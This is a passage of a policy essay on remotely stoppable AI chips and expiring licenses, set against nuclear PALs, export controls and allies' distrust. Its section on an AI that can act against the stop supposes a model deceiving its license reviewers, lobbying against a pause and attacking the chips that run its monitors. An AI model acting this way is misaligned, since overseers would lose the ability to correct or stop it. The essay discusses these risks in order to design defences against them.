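The usual reply is that a few chips can't do much work. A terabyte of weights would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, so a thief could run the model on two ordinary eight-chip servers. A developer with 100,000 chips could run more than 6,000 pairs of these servers. An AI would need computing power on the developer's scale to attack thousands of targets at once or do the work of a large research laboratory. In 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, a large share of the computing power behind leading models was in relatively few data centers, where regulators could reach it.

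This reply holds for harms that need a lot of computing, but some need little. Sastry and colleagues point out that a protein-folding model can be useful with only a handful of runs, and that a successor might identify new pathogens with as little computing. Better algorithms and chips also make a given capability cheaper every year. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that controls on computing may delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not prevent it, and that society should use the delay to build defenses.

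Training is becoming harder to confine as well. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Such a run has no single point where a regulator could stop it. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones.

A chip lock therefore can't do for a model what a PAL does for a bomb. The PAL goes wherever the bomb goes, but a chip lock protects against a model only while its weights stay on locked chips. Keeping them there is a job for computer security, which has to succeed before anyone needs to shut the model down.

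### An AI that can act against the stop

The PAL's designers planned only for human adversaries, since a bomb cannot interfere with its own lock. An AI system may be running on the chips that officials want to stop, and those officials may be using it while they decide whether to renew its license. Current models sometimes act beyond what their operators have authorized.

The hardware proposals deal fairly well with an AI that attacks the lock directly. In Petrie's design, the circuits that check licenses are separate from the software the chip runs, and a model can't sign a license without the private key. The people who sign licenses are easier to influence. A model might give them misleading evidence about its own behavior, or argue persuasively that a pause would be a mistake. Even without deceiving anyone, it might be so useful that nobody wants to interrupt it.

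An expiring license has an advantage over a kill signal here. To survive a kill signal, an AI only has to stop one command from being sent or received, but under a license it needs a new approval each time the old one expires. Suppose officials review a daily license and each review has a 10 percent chance of catching a problem. If the reviews were independent, the AI would have about a 4 percent chance of passing thirty of them (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). In practice, the same people would probably look at the same kind of evidence each day, so whatever fooled them once could fool them again. Reviewers may also become less careful after thirty routine approvals.

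Sastry and colleagues raise the opposite danger, that a misaligned AI could use a remote shutdown mechanism to disable other people's computers. For an AI trying to escape control, the chips running the systems that monitor it would be an obvious target.

The best defense against both dangers is to divide the decision among people who don't depend on the model under review, and to keep the signing keys on equipment it can't reach. But companies already use AI to monitor AI, because people can't read everything the models produce. Reviewers who refused all such help would be harder for a model to influence but would miss more. They could use a different model, but two models trained in similar ways may miss the same problems.

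### Locks on other people's chips

Kennedy could order locks for the weapons in Europe because they belonged to the United States. The armed forces resented the locks, but they couldn't buy nuclear weapons elsewhere. Most AI chips belong to companies, and many of the chips are abroad. A customer who dislikes a lock can look for another supplier. The foreign buyer of a licensed chip must also keep getting authorization from the seller to use it. Nuclear weapons offer no precedent for this arrangement, since no government has ever bought one on such terms.

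The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed chip locks soon after the first proposals for offline licensing in January 2024. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro argues that the locks would raise costs without benefiting customers, and that users everywhere would worry that Washington could shut down their computers. He also accuses American officials of a double standard, since they object to the possibility that China could disable cars on American roads or cranes in American ports.

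The argument about cost is the weakest of these. Petrie's security blocks would take up very little of a chip, though designing and testing them would cost more than the silicon. The argument about trust has become stronger since Castro made it. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for China under American export limits, contained a back door. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no evidence of one. The suspicion may have been partly a pretext, since China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but an American proposal was enough for the regulator to raise it.

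America's allies are worried too. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology at the European Commission, said it wanted to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) explains why Europeans take the risk seriously. After the United States sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the court was at risk of losing its Microsoft email. The June order against Anthropic's models then cut off allies along with everyone else.

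The Commission has proposed a law that would sort cloud and AI services into four levels by how independent they are from foreign control. Government agencies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work. But Chavez points out that even a European-owned service may run on American chips. If those chips needed licenses from Washington, European ownership of the data center would not keep them running.

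### What might persuade buyers

Chavez wants the United States to limit by law its own power to cut off allies. It could do so only for listed reasons, such as an ally passing technology to banned users or stealing model weights. Except in emergencies, the ally would get notice and a chance to fix the problem. A complete cutoff would be the last resort, and AI systems behind essential services such as health care would keep running. His proposal covers sanctions and export controls, but the same rules could govern an authorizer that issues licenses built into chips.

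As he says himself, a promise not to cut someone off can disappear with the next president, while the power to do it remains. GPS suggests a more convincing kind of promise. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. Foreign users could trust the signal more because Washington was giving up a means of control, whereas a chip lock adds one.

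Several governments could share control of the licenses instead. Ansari discusses a proposal that would require approval from all of a chosen group of governments, or from a majority. Requiring every government's approval would be worse for a worried buyer than depending on Washington alone, because any one of them could refuse. If any two of five governments could renew a license, Washington could block renewal only if three others also refused. That would reassure buyers, but it would also let two friendly governments keep a dangerous project running. Nobody has designed such a system in detail.

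The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent for inspecting other countries' facilities but not for switching them off. Ansari notes that the agency works with the consent of its member states and can't disable a nuclear plant remotely.

Supporters of locks also argue, more practically, that the alternative may be no chips at all. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls in the hardware could target particular uses, so governments would not have to deny chips to whole countries. One reseller has said it would accept a similar bargain. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring export licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with business in Malaysia, who complained about the extra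 work but said his company would adopt Nvidia's tracking software if that helped customers get approval. That software reports on chips, and a customer might feel differently about a device that could stop the chips from working.

### Nvidia and Congress in late 2026

Nvidia has publicly objected that kill switches create single points of failure. This objection applies less to the thousands of separate blocks in Petrie's chip than to the signing keys that all those blocks depend on.

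On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, which checks where chips are and whether they are the ones the customer bought. The software had previously been optional. According to Martin, it monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about half a percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted.

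Nvidia may have known for some time that tracking was feasible. Its trade association told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act were "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing. If his account is right, lawmakers should be careful with industry claims that other chip controls are impossible, although tracking a chip is much easier than building a lock that its owner can't remove.

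The Chip Security Act is close to passing. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott backed adding it and two other bills to the annual defense bill. Politico called this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the bills needed to join the package. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

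None of the three had become law by December 4, and as Faisal describes them, none would require chips that can be stopped remotely. Congress seems ready to make exporters account for their chips, but mandatory locks would need a separate political fight. Tracking would at least create records of where the chips are, which any later licensing scheme would need.

### Chips already in use

The PAL program took about fourteen years to reach all the weapons it covered, even though the government owned them all and knew where they were. Millions of AI chips are already in data centers without hardware locks, and nobody has a complete list of them. A firmware update could add a weaker lock to some of these chips, but an owner who objects to locks has no reason to install it.

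Ansari cites estimates that hardware locks would not be in widespread use until the 2030s, even if a leading company started work now. A law could require locks on all new chips after a set date, but older chips would keep running. The law might even prolong their use, because unlocked chips would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid control.

As the industry grows, unlocked chips make up a smaller share of computing capacity. Suppose every new chip has a lock from a certain date, total capacity doubles each year, and no old chip breaks. After four years, unlocked chips would provide one sixteenth of total capacity, or about 6 percent. Anyone trying to train a model that could compete with the best would then need locked chips.

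But there would be as many unlocked chips as before, and better algorithms would let them do more. Sastry and colleagues note that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls over time, while the computing needed to stay at the frontier rises. Old chips without locks therefore soon become useless for staying at the frontier but more useful for reaching any fixed level. Locks would thus restrain the leading developers better than they would stop others from repeating what those developers did a few years earlier.

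Chip locks also have a deadline that the PAL never had. The United States made its own warheads, so it could add locks whenever it chose. Governments can demand locks on AI chips only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. Ansari warns that developing and deploying the locks could take about as long as this concentration lasts. Very strict export controls could shorten that time, since in one model he cites they can speed up the growth of a rival's own chip industry.

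### Retaliation and shutdown

Perimetr can only launch missiles at an attacker after an attack, so it can protect the leaders in Moscow only if the enemy expects the retaliation and fears it. An AI stop works directly on the hardware, whether or not the AI or anyone else fears it or believes in it beforehand. Its builders can also use it and test it openly, whereas a threat of nuclear retaliation has failed if anyone has to carry it out.

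This difference reverses an enemy's incentives. A country that knows about Perimetr has a reason not to attack the Soviet or Russian command system, because an attack could launch the missiles. But a country has a reason to attack a chip licensing system if its rival's economy runs on the licensed chips, because the attack would stop the chips without triggering automatic retaliation. The backup keys, emergency delivery routes and longer licenses that Petrie recommends would make such an attack harder, and the victim could still retaliate by other means.

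A government could use an AI stop to punish others, although that isn't its purpose. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed cutting off a Swiss bank, MBaer, from the American financial system. Chavez recounts that the bank gave up a legal appeal the next day and went into liquidation, although the Treasury never finalized the measure. The bank was already fighting a Swiss order revoking its license, so the American threat wasn't its only problem. A government that controlled chip licenses could put similar pressure on a company or country by hinting that it might not renew them. Foreign buyers therefore have a reason to refuse the lock even if they agree that someone should be able to stop a dangerous AI.
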